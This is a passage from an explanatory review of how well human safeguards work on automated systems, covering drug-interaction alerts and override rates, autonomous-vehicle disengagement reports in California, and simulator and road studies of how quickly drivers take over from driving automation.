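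Strom advised reserving hard stops for drugs with no acceptable use in the patient concerned. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A hard stop on that prescription will rarely delay treatment a patient needs.

### Effects on patients

Warnings are supposed to prevent harm, and changes in prescribing are only a step towards that. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for controlled studies that compared care with and without interaction warnings. They found eight, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total. These studies come closer than Strom's trials to measuring whether a warning changes what clinicians do, because they include clinicians who worked without one.

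Interaction warnings changed prescribing, with an odds ratio of 2.08, but the confidence interval (1.01 to 4.27) barely excluded no effect. The odds of the adverse interactions that the warnings targeted fell by 14%, which could easily be chance. Death rates were 0.14% with the warnings and 0.07% without, a difference that could also be chance. The eight studies therefore did not show that interaction warnings protect patients, though they could have missed a small or inconsistent effect.

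*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favourable. It covers 69 studies of many kinds of warning. Almost all found better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patient outcomes found a benefit there too. The review singles out a study of dosing for patients with poor kidney function as compelling evidence on outcomes. Kidney warnings are also the ones that the doctors in Nanji's study most often overrode wrongly, so they may be a case where the advice is good and getting doctors to follow it would be worthwhile. The review also describes an alert that seems to have done harm. It was meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery, and surgical infections rose after it was introduced.

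### Is alert fatigue real?

The standard explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians get so worn down by irrelevant warnings that they dismiss important ones too. Van der Sijs began her research after doctors at her hospital complained of useless warnings and admitted to often overriding them without reading them. In a British survey she cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding drug interaction warnings without checking them.

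Even careful clinicians would override most warnings if most were false. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. To support the fatigue hypothesis, a study has to show that receiving more warnings makes clinicians less likely to respond to valid ones.

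The best evidence in its favour comes from changes over time. At a Boston teaching hospital, the share of allergy warnings that doctors overrode rose from about half to about three quarters over five years. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more, than nurses who received fewer than ten. Neither result is conclusive. The Boston figures count all overrides, so a growing share of false alarms would produce the same rise. The nurses with more alerts may have had busier shifts, which alone could explain the overrides.

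Other findings fit the hypothesis poorly. The 2006 review found no relation between the number of warnings a system produced and the share doctors overrode, although it had few studies to compare. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of warnings. Doctors also distinguish between warnings. In one hospital in the 2006 review, they overrode 93% of low-level interaction warnings but only 27% of high-level overdose warnings.

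Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest a way to tell whether doctors override warnings out of fatigue or judgment. If fatigue were the only cause, doctors would override all types of warning at similar rates, and inappropriate overrides would be most common for the most relevant type. If the rates differ by type, doctors are weighing the warnings, perhaps badly, and clearer wording could help more than fewer warnings. The outpatient figures above give a mixed result on this test. Override rates for allergy, age, kidney and drug-list warnings all fall between 77% and 85%, which suggests fatigue. But the same doctors overrode only 28.6% of warnings about duplicate drugs, so they were not dismissing every warning.

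One problem is that few researchers have defined alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. They propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. In the formula for binding, that means tracking *c*, the chance of a safe response to a real warning, over months or years. Until hospitals do so, we can reasonably attribute some overrides to fatigue, but not most of them.

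### Filters that suppress low-value warnings

Fewer false alarms would help, whatever causes the overrides. One way to reduce them is to switch off the warnings that doctors nearly always dismiss. Van der Sijs asked specialists, residents and hospital pharmacists about 24 such warnings and found few that could safely be turned off across a whole hospital, because a drug combination that is harmless on one ward may be dangerous on another.

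Machine learning could be used to decide patient by patient whether to show a warning. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 set of case studies, describes MedAware, a commercial system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's rule-based software, MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer warnings. Its warnings were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. That last figure makes most sense as a rate per warning. If so, MedAware led to about a twelfth as many changes in total, and the comparison doesn't show whether the lost changes mattered.

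Besides filtering warnings, MedAware raises its own. When researchers applied it to records from two academic medical centres in Boston, it generated 10,668 warnings, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid. The study valued the adverse events potentially prevented at more than $60 per warning in outpatient care. This is a projection of what might have happened if doctors had seen and acted on the warnings, not a count of patients who avoided harm.

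Other projects focus on allergy warnings, a sensible target because doctors are often right to override them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) searches patients' records for statements that they have tolerated the drug. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes a prototype, HELIOT, that combines such histories with each product's ingredients and made fewer errors than conventional rules on a set of synthetic patients. It also raises the question of whether software should be able to correct the allergy record itself. A wrong correction would disable the check for that patient's later prescriptions as well as the current one.

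There is little evidence on how these tools affect overrides and patients. According to the 2026 review of nurses and prescribers, using machine learning to suppress alerts has proved feasible only in single-site studies. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, prospectively tested a machine-learning system called MedGuard, but without a comparison group. None of this work yet matches Strom's trials, in which random assignment revealed both a large effect on prescribing and a harm that the ethics board had not expected.

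Some filters also learn from each doctor's responses and suppress the kinds of warning that the doctor tends to dismiss. This works well if the dismissals are sound, as they mostly are for allergy warnings. But Nanji's outpatient doctors overrode kidney warnings just as often, so a filter trained on their responses would learn to hide those too. This would lower the override rate but remove the safeguard for the patients whose doctors were most often wrong to override it.

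## Disengagement records from autonomous vehicle tests

When a company tests an automated driving system on public roads, the safeguard is usually a trained driver behind the wheel, who takes over when the car goes wrong. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report these events, called disengagements, every year from 2014 until 2026, when the duties in its *Reporting Requirements* replaced the annual reports. Journalists and campaigners used the reports to compare companies, dividing each one's test miles by its disengagements. The comparison was unfair because companies didn't all count the same events.

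### From the driver's intervention to the published figure

Suppose a test car is driving down a street when a van edges out of a driveway. The test driver brakes, which ends automated driving, and the car's computer logs the disengagement and the sensor data from around that time. An engineer later reviews the log and may simulate what the car would have done next. The company then decides whether it has to report the event.

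Under the old rules, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, determined which disengagements a company had to report. With a test driver at the wheel, the company had to report when the car left autonomous mode because of a detected failure of the technology, or because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control".

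Whether safety required the takeover depends on what the software would have done without it. If the software had seen the van and was about to brake, the driver didn't need to take over, but if it had missed the van, she may have prevented a crash. She couldn't know which was true, and it would have been wrong to wait and find out.

Other parts of the definition also need judgement. If a car stops safely behind a parked lorry and stays there, it is unclear whether the technology has failed under the rule. A driver who sees trouble coming and takes over ten seconds early may not have taken "immediate" control, although she did her job better than someone who grabs the wheel at the last moment.

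Each company settled these questions for itself, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. California's summaries defined disengagements more loosely than its regulation did. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a disengagement as a driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern", which would cover almost any takeover.

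If the company decided to report the event with the van, it had to describe the cause in language a non-technical person could understand, including details such as weather, traffic and construction. The state provided no list of causes. The company also had to state the type of road and who had ended automated driving: the test driver, the car, a remote operator or a passenger. It did not have to state how quickly the driver reacted. By 1 January, it submitted its disengagements for the year to the end of November, along with each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. If it decided not to report the event, the event never entered the public record, and outsiders could not check that decision.

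### What the California reports contain

Between September 2014 and November 2018, test cars in California drove 3,669,472 miles, disengaged 159,840 times and had 124 crashes, according to figures that Khan and colleagues take from a study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak. That is an average of one disengagement every 23 miles, but two companies accounted for about 147,000 of the disengagements, so the average does not represent the other companies well.

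Boggs, Arvin and Khattak set those 147,000 aside because the two companies had described every human takeover simply as "operator takeover". They also excluded planned tests, events in parking facilities, and events whose cause or initiator they could not determine. The study's findings on causes come from the remaining 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the record. Humans had started 75% of these.

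Later reports were not much more informative. Khan and colleagues analysed 8,216 disengagements from 2022 and 6,562 from 2023, and the number of distinct descriptions was only 4% of the number of reports. In 2022, companies used 238 descriptions for all 8,216 events. Humans initiated 86% of the disengagements in the two years, often out of caution, because companies tell test drivers to disengage if they have any doubt.

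One or two companies can also dominate the statewide figures. Apple submitted about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The state's total fell by a fifth between those years, but without Apple it rose by about half. Over the same period, the share of distinct descriptions that cited problems with controlling the car rose from 11% to 28%, but this does not show a trend in the technology. The rise was largely due to Bosch, which started reporting in 2023 and wrote 45% of that year's distinct descriptions, most of them about control.

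Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the final reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025. That is more than double the total that California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* reported for the year before. The DMV's 2026 announcement gives no statewide count of disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of robotaxis, takes figures for three companies from the state's data in *New CA DMV Numbers*. The table compares them with 2018 rates that The Robot Report, a trade publication, compiled from the same series.

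| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Reported disengagements, 2025 | Miles per disengagement, 2025 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 1,923 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 11,017 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1,028 |

Nuro's rate had been 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024, with 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles.

### Simulating what the car would have done

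The chance of safe action without the safeguard, *b*, is easier to estimate for test cars than for hospitals, because engineers can rerun the car's software on the recorded data. According to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, Google tested its disengagements in a simulator, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later published its method.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. For each disengagement, the simulation worked as follows:

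1. It started the car with the position, speed and acceleration it had just before the operator took over, and ran the same software version on the recorded sensor data. This gave the path the car would have taken.
2. It compared this path with the paths that other road users actually took. If the paths never overlapped, Waymo counted no contact.
3. If they did overlap, it replaced the other person's recorded path with a model of how a human would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
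4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the likely injuries from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car had hit.

The third step is needed because people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on at the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulation slowed the test car but kept the following car at its recorded speed, it would produce a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

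Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, and expected none of them to cause severe injuries. The cars actually touched something 20 times, but the paper counts two of those contacts as simulated because they would have been worse without the operator's takeover. In the other 27 cases, the operator took over and avoided a contact that the simulation predicted. If the simulations are right, the operators were a strong safeguard, preventing more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred.

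Operators were much better at preventing some collisions than others. Of the 15 angled collisions, in which one vehicle turns or crosses in front of another, 14 were simulated, meaning the operator had avoided them. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 were real. In most of those, someone ran into the back of a Waymo car that was stopped or slowing, and there was little an operator could do.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The 27 that did were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 230 miles or so. In its 2018 report to California, Waymo gave a figure of one every 11,017 miles, almost fifty times as far apart. The roads and the years differ, but much of the gap must come from the definition. Schwall and colleagues count every exit from automated driving, including routine ones, whereas the California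 rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

The results also depend on how the simulation treats other road users. In the second step, they move as they did after the operator took over, even though they may have been reacting to the operator's driving. Waymo applies its model of human reactions only when the paths overlap, so the model can remove contacts but not add them. The simulation could therefore miss a case where a cyclist would have swerved into another car to avoid the Waymo vehicle.

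The model also gives a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. If the modelled driver brakes in time but one real driver in ten would not have, the simulation records no contact and omits the 10% risk of a collision. Over a hundred such cases, it would miss about ten collisions. Waymo says it chose single responses for transparency and simplicity, and that future models may give different results.

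Some simulations of what would have happened without the operator's takeover use pessimistic assumptions. One night, a car driving in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo vehicle, and the operator took over. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver would have swerved in time, the takeover did not prevent a collision.

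These simulations cover only a few seconds and start from real events, so they are more trustworthy than scenarios that engineers invent. But the reaction models are proprietary to Waymo. When a company also uses simulation to decide what to report, overestimating how well other people avoid crashes will keep events out of the public record.

### Thirty disengagements in Munich

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a test small enough to examine every event. In September 2025, the Technical University of Munich team ran a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software on a fixed suburban route. Over 26 rides and 236 km, the safety driver or a remote operator took control 30 times, an average of once every 7.9 km.

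The study counted any unplanned takeover that changed how the van moved. An expert then reviewed the recorded data and put each event into one of five classes. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the old California rule, which the study did not apply.

| Class | What the expert concluded | Reportable under the old California rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the takeover | Yes |
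| Precautionary | The van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered | Arguable, since safety may not have required the takeover |
| Regulatory violation | The van would have broken a traffic rule, with no immediate danger | Probably, as a failure of the technology |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely and could not continue | Only if getting stuck counts as a failure |
| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally | No |

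A company with these 30 events could have justified reporting 24 disengagements, by excluding only the six false positives, or far fewer, by counting only the critical failures. The lower count would have given it more miles per disengagement, even though the van, driver and route were the same.

A simple count of disengagements also gives every event the same weight. Twice, the link between the software and the van failed during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. Eight times, the software lost track of an object it had already detected. Once, the object was a bus, and the van began to accelerate toward it. Six other disengagements happened because the van got stuck behind vehicles stopped in its lane, which is a nuisance for passengers but much less dangerous.

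The study attributes the six false positives, 20% of the total, to an over-cautious driver who did not trust the system enough. In five, the van was approaching an object it had detected, and in the sixth it was approaching the stop line at a traffic light. The expert could see afterwards that these takeovers were unnecessary, but the driver had to decide beforehand, in a van that sometimes lost track of objects in front of it and had misread red lights three times. Six unnecessary takeovers seem acceptable if the same caution helps drivers catch the dangerous failures. A team that pressed its drivers to avoid unnecessary takeovers might improve its figures while making the test less safe.

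The 20% figure is also rough, because with only 30 events, chance alone could produce it if the long-run share were anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the severity classes are subjective and that they did not use the drivers' own accounts of why they intervened. The expert reviewed only the moments when someone took over, so the study can't measure how often the driver should have intervened but didn't.

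### What a company's rate can show

We can separate the things that affect a company's figure. Leaving aside disengagements that the car starts, the number of reported disengagements per 1,000 miles is

**(f × t × s) + (u × v)**

where:

- *f* is the number of situations per 1,000 miles that the car would mishandle on its own.
- *t* is the chance that the driver takes over in such a situation.
- *s* is the share of those takeovers that the company reports.
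- *u* is the number of unnecessary takeovers per 1,000 miles.
- *v* is the share of unnecessary takeovers that the company reports.

Only *f* describes how well the car drives, and even *f* depends on the roads. Suppose company A's car mishandles two situations per 1,000 miles and company B's mishandles one. Drivers at both companies catch 90% of these and also take over unnecessarily five times per 1,000 miles. Company A reports half of the necessary takeovers and none of the unnecessary ones, while company B reports everything. Company A then publishes 1,111 miles per disengagement and company B publishes 169, so company B's car looks more than six times worse even though it mishandles half as many situations.

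Inattentive drivers also make the figure look better. If company A's drivers started looking at their phones and caught only 45% of the dangerous situations, its rate would double to 2,222 miles per disengagement.

Within one programme, many of these factors may stay roughly constant, and then a change in the rate is evidence about the car. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in 2016. In 2018 it drove twice as far and had about 115, judging by its published rate. That drop in the rate is too large to be chance, and if Waymo kept its definition of a disengagement and its mix of roads about the same, its cars had probably improved.

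Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646, so its disengagements per mile roughly tripled. With 103 disengagements in one year and 244 in the next, chance is not a plausible explanation. Consumer Watchdog presents the fall as a reason to doubt the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid. The software may have got worse, but preparing a new service could also have meant new vehicles, harder streets or more cautious drivers. The rate doesn't show which of these changed, but it is a good reason to ask Nuro.

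Comparisons between companies are much weaker. In 2018 the published rate was 11,017 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 1.1 for Apple, a ten-thousandfold gap that surely reflects more than the quality of the cars. BMW's rate came from only 41 miles of testing and Telenav's from 30. Companies also test on different roads, and a mile of city street with pedestrians is harder than a mile of motorway. Many do much of their testing outside California, but the reports cover only testing within the state.

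Even for large programmes, company rankings are hard to interpret. Waymo drove nearly six times as many miles per disengagement as Zoox in 2018, but Zoox drove three times as many as Waymo in 2025. Zoox had only 20 disengagements in 2025, so its underlying rate could plausibly be from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. That whole range is well above Waymo's 19,234, so chance doesn't explain Zoox's lead, but differences in the roads driven or in how each company defines a disengagement could. Companies also don't have to report disengagements from commercial services, so a company that moves its easier driving into such a service may leave the harder driving in its test figures.

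Some companies have no disengagement figures to compare. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. California did not require disengagement reports for systems below Level 3, regardless of how many miles customers drove with them.

The DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". For a fair comparison, the companies' cars would need to drive the same route, their drivers would need the same instructions, and an independent reviewer would need to classify every takeover by the same criteria. The reviewer would also have to look for moments when a driver should have taken over and did not.

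## Takeover studies: how quickly and how well drivers regain control

Disengagement counts show little about how well drivers take over. Researchers have mostly studied takeovers in driving simulators, where they time the driver's response after the car returns control.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film on a tablet. The car detects a closed lane 233 metres ahead. Its software can't handle the closure, which makes this a *system limit*, so the car sounds a *takeover request*. It will reach the closure in seven seconds, which is the driver's *time budget*. She looks up, drops the tablet and puts her hands on the wheel, her first movement back to the controls. She then checks her mirror and steers towards the next lane, her first deliberate input. She has stable control only once the car is travelling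 steadily in the new lane.

A driver's *takeover time* depends on when researchers stop timing. ISO 21959, a technical report on human performance in automated driving, defines it as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example when her hands reach the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. If a driver touches the wheel after 1.5 seconds and steers after three, either figure could be reported as her takeover time. Liang and colleagues prefer to use the first deliberate input,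 partly because getting ready is largely a reflex and takes about as long in one situation as in another.

Measured response time also depends on which control is timed. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 36 people in a simulator where the automation switched off just before a bend. Response times peaked at 1.29 seconds for steering, 4.27 seconds for the accelerator and 5.11 seconds for the brake. A study that timed only braking would therefore have reported response times about four times as long as one that timed only steering.

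### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied even more. The table shows how the mean changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

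| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 seconds |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 second |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |

Drivers took longer to regain control when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. In one experiment, participants had to brake for a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. People who have a minute can finish a sentence, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before taking over. An average takeover time is therefore a poor estimate of how fast drivers can react,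 and a slower average isn't necessarily worse.

A handheld device more clearly limits the driver's ability to take over, since she has to put it down and move her arms. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when they might have to take over urgently.

The practice effect suggests that drivers take over faster in experiments than they would in daily use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the averages include practised takeovers. An owner who has to take over twice a year is more like a participant on the first attempt than on the second. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted, although those failures matter most for safety.

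### Test drivers and simulator volunteers

California's disengagement rule initially required companies to report how long test drivers took to take over after an alert. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in which four manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis.

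Test drivers have advantages over simulator volunteers. They are trained, they know the software is unfinished, and watching it is their job. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) reports that one company had its operators keep one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the switch that turns automation off. Every takeover the company timed took less than a second. In the simulator studies, by contrast, participants were doing something other than driving in 377 of the 520 conditions.

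Volunteers in a simulator also have less reason to hurry, because a crash can't hurt them. Favaro and colleagues list a 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues in which takeovers took 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track and 4.56 seconds in a simulator. We can't say how much of the gap between the California figures and Zhang's was caused by the simulators, because the drivers and their tasks differed too. Liang and colleagues nevertheless treat the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators.

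Volunteers know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, and test drivers have training. An ordinary owner who has gone months without a takeover request has neither, and she may well be slower than both groups.

The California figures are also rough. Lv and colleagues found no standard way of measuring takeover time, and the companies did not adequately describe their own methods. One company's average of 3.06 seconds excludes three recorded times of 29, 737 and 14,284 seconds. The last, nearly four hours, must be a logging error, but the 29 seconds could come from a driver who was slow to respond. Another company did not time every takeover because some needed no measurable input. For example, if a car is already going straight at a safe speed, the driver may only have to hold the wheel.

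### Why a budget set at the mean fails many drivers

Takeover data normally include a few very slow takeovers. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, report that 487 takeovers by Mercedes-Benz test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.90. Because no time can be below zero, a spread that wide means some drivers took much longer than the rest. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers under no time pressure, from Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017).

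To see what this means for time budgets, suppose that takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, similar to several groups in Liang's review, and that they follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of high values. Half the drivers would then make their first deliberate input within 2.7 seconds, and the slower drivers would raise the mean to three.

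Drivers also need time after that input to steer around the obstacle or stop. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, four seconds was the shortest margin that kept collisions within a preset limit. The last column of the table applies that margin to the invented drivers.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not steered or braked when it runs out | Drivers who have not done so with four seconds left |
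|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 9% | 98% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 41% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 4% |
| 12 seconds | Less than 0.1% | 1% |

With a time budget equal to the mean, 41% of drivers haven't begun to respond when time runs out. A budget of seven seconds, which researchers often use for distracted drivers, gives nearly everyone here time to start but leaves 41% too little time to finish. The exact percentages depend on the assumed distribution, and the slowest drivers' times are the hardest to estimate. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages can't show what budget is safe.

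To give drivers more warning, the car must detect hazards from further away. At 120 km/h, a 12-second warning means detecting the closed lane from 400 metres away. If the car can't do that reliably, it could drive more slowly, or its maker could forbid the activities that make drivers slow to respond.

No fixed time budget for taking over suits every driver and road. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different people, tasks and speeds. One study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

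A time budget can be too long. A driver who is asked to take over well before she can see a reason may think the request is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence that short budgets are dangerous. Studies of very long budgets mostly found that safety stopped improving, and Liang and colleagues expect the losses to be mainly in comfort and efficiency. In one experiment, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

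The review recommends that cars predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. The car could use sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, a camera that follows the driver's gaze, and information about the traffic. This would help if the predictions were accurate, but a car that mistook a drowsy driver for an alert one could give that driver too little time.

### Quick takeovers can still be bad ones

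Favaro and colleagues told participants to stay in their lane if the automation switched off. Most started steering quickly, but 69% left the lane unintentionally. All but one described their takeover as successful.

On average, the car strayed up to 1.45 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.60 metres when the same people drove the bend manually. Its wheels crossed the lane marking at 0.85 metres. The average was 0.91 metres for drivers travelling at 55 mph and 1.99 metres for those at 65 mph. The test was hard because the automation switched off the moment the alarm sounded, leaving drivers no time budget. Even so, they would have seemed to do well if judged only by how soon they steered.

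A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a high mental workload. A driver who slams on the brakes after one second scores better on takeover time than one who checks her mirror and changes lanes smoothly after three.

To judge the quality of a takeover, researchers record collisions, the hardest braking, the car's position in the lane and the *time to collision*, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. These measures can conflict. Braking hard raises the minimum time to collision, which counts as a better takeover, but it is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover quality in the literature and found no agreed standard, so two studies can judge similar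 takeovers differently.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews evidence that drivers who were more aware of the traffic put their hands back on the wheel sooner. However, they did not always make their first deliberate input sooner, especially in complex situations, and their takeovers were not reliably better. Mental load and spare mental capacity seemed to matter more than awareness.

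Much less evidence comes from real roads. Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's meta-analysis used real cars. Wang and Zhou help fill this gap with data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 assistance in everyday driving. They analyse 6,206 that happened while the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, and exclude planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

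In 2,031 of these cases, the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. Drivers tend to step in when a gap is shrinking, and braking takes time to work, so this doesn't show that the takeovers made things worse. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance ended. About a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. Measuring only until the driver's first input will often miss the most dangerous moment.

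### Taking over without a request

Wang and Zhou could not calculate ordinary takeover times for many of these events, because there was no takeover request to measure from. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off. The gap was typically under a tenth of a second, so the order partly reflects how each system reacts to the pedals and wheel.

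In Zhang's meta-analysis, 486 of the 520 mean takeover times come from conditions with a takeover request, so they mostly measure how quickly people override a machine when it prompts them. That is useful at Level 3, but at Level 2 a driver who answers every request within two seconds may still miss a stopped lorry that the car hasn't detected.

If we treat the takeover request as the safeguard, takeover studies provide evidence about *c*, the chance that a driver responds safely to a signal, but little evidence about *b′*, the chance that a driver acts safely when the car gives none. California's records had the same gap. For example, one manufacturer recorded a takeover time of zero whenever the driver took over without a request, no matter how long the driver had taken to notice the problem.

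Wang and Zhou's recordings contain some evidence about unprompted takeovers. The study used the drivers' own braking after takeovers to model how a human would approach a slower vehicle. It examined 1,887 approaches with the assistance on, 308 of which ended with the assistance switching off. The assistance was more likely to switch off when the car was closing the gap faster than the model predicted, so drivers seem to respond to how the car is driving as well as to its alarms. But nobody judged which of the other 1,579 approaches needed a takeover, so the data don't show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

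Drivers' own accounts are consistent with these findings. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users. The users said they took over because they expected the system to fail, saw it steer erratically or run a red light, or thought the road or weather unsuitable. Some took over because a passenger was uncomfortable or the car's behaviour embarrassed them. Most were men, and the researchers recruited them through online communities, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average. They also couldn't report hazards they had failed to notice.

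### Does shared steering keep drivers involved?

How a car responds to small steering corrections may affect whether drivers make them. Some Level 2 systems allow *cooperative steering*, letting the driver adjust the car's position within the lane while the assistance stays on. Others stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, and the driver may have to switch them back on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan/Infiniti's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. The owners watched videos from the driver's viewpoint and said what they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in another, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out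 of their lane.

Owners with cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing the steady trailer, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 26% for the steady trailer and 29% for the weaving one.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be less willing to step in when they have to keep reactivating the system. This is plausible, since extra effort also deterred some doctors from overriding drug warnings. The added effort could protect patients, but in a Level 2 car it discourages the corrections that keep the car safe.

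The survey can't show that cooperative steering caused the difference, because people who buy a Nissan or a Ford may differ from those who buy a Tesla or a General Motors car. Each group included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving under some conditions, so a hands-on requirement alone doesn't explain the difference. The groups also gave similar answers about their hands when the road was clear, which makes a general habit of holding the wheel a less likely explanation. But on the same clear road, owners with cooperative steering were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side, so they may simply like steering more.

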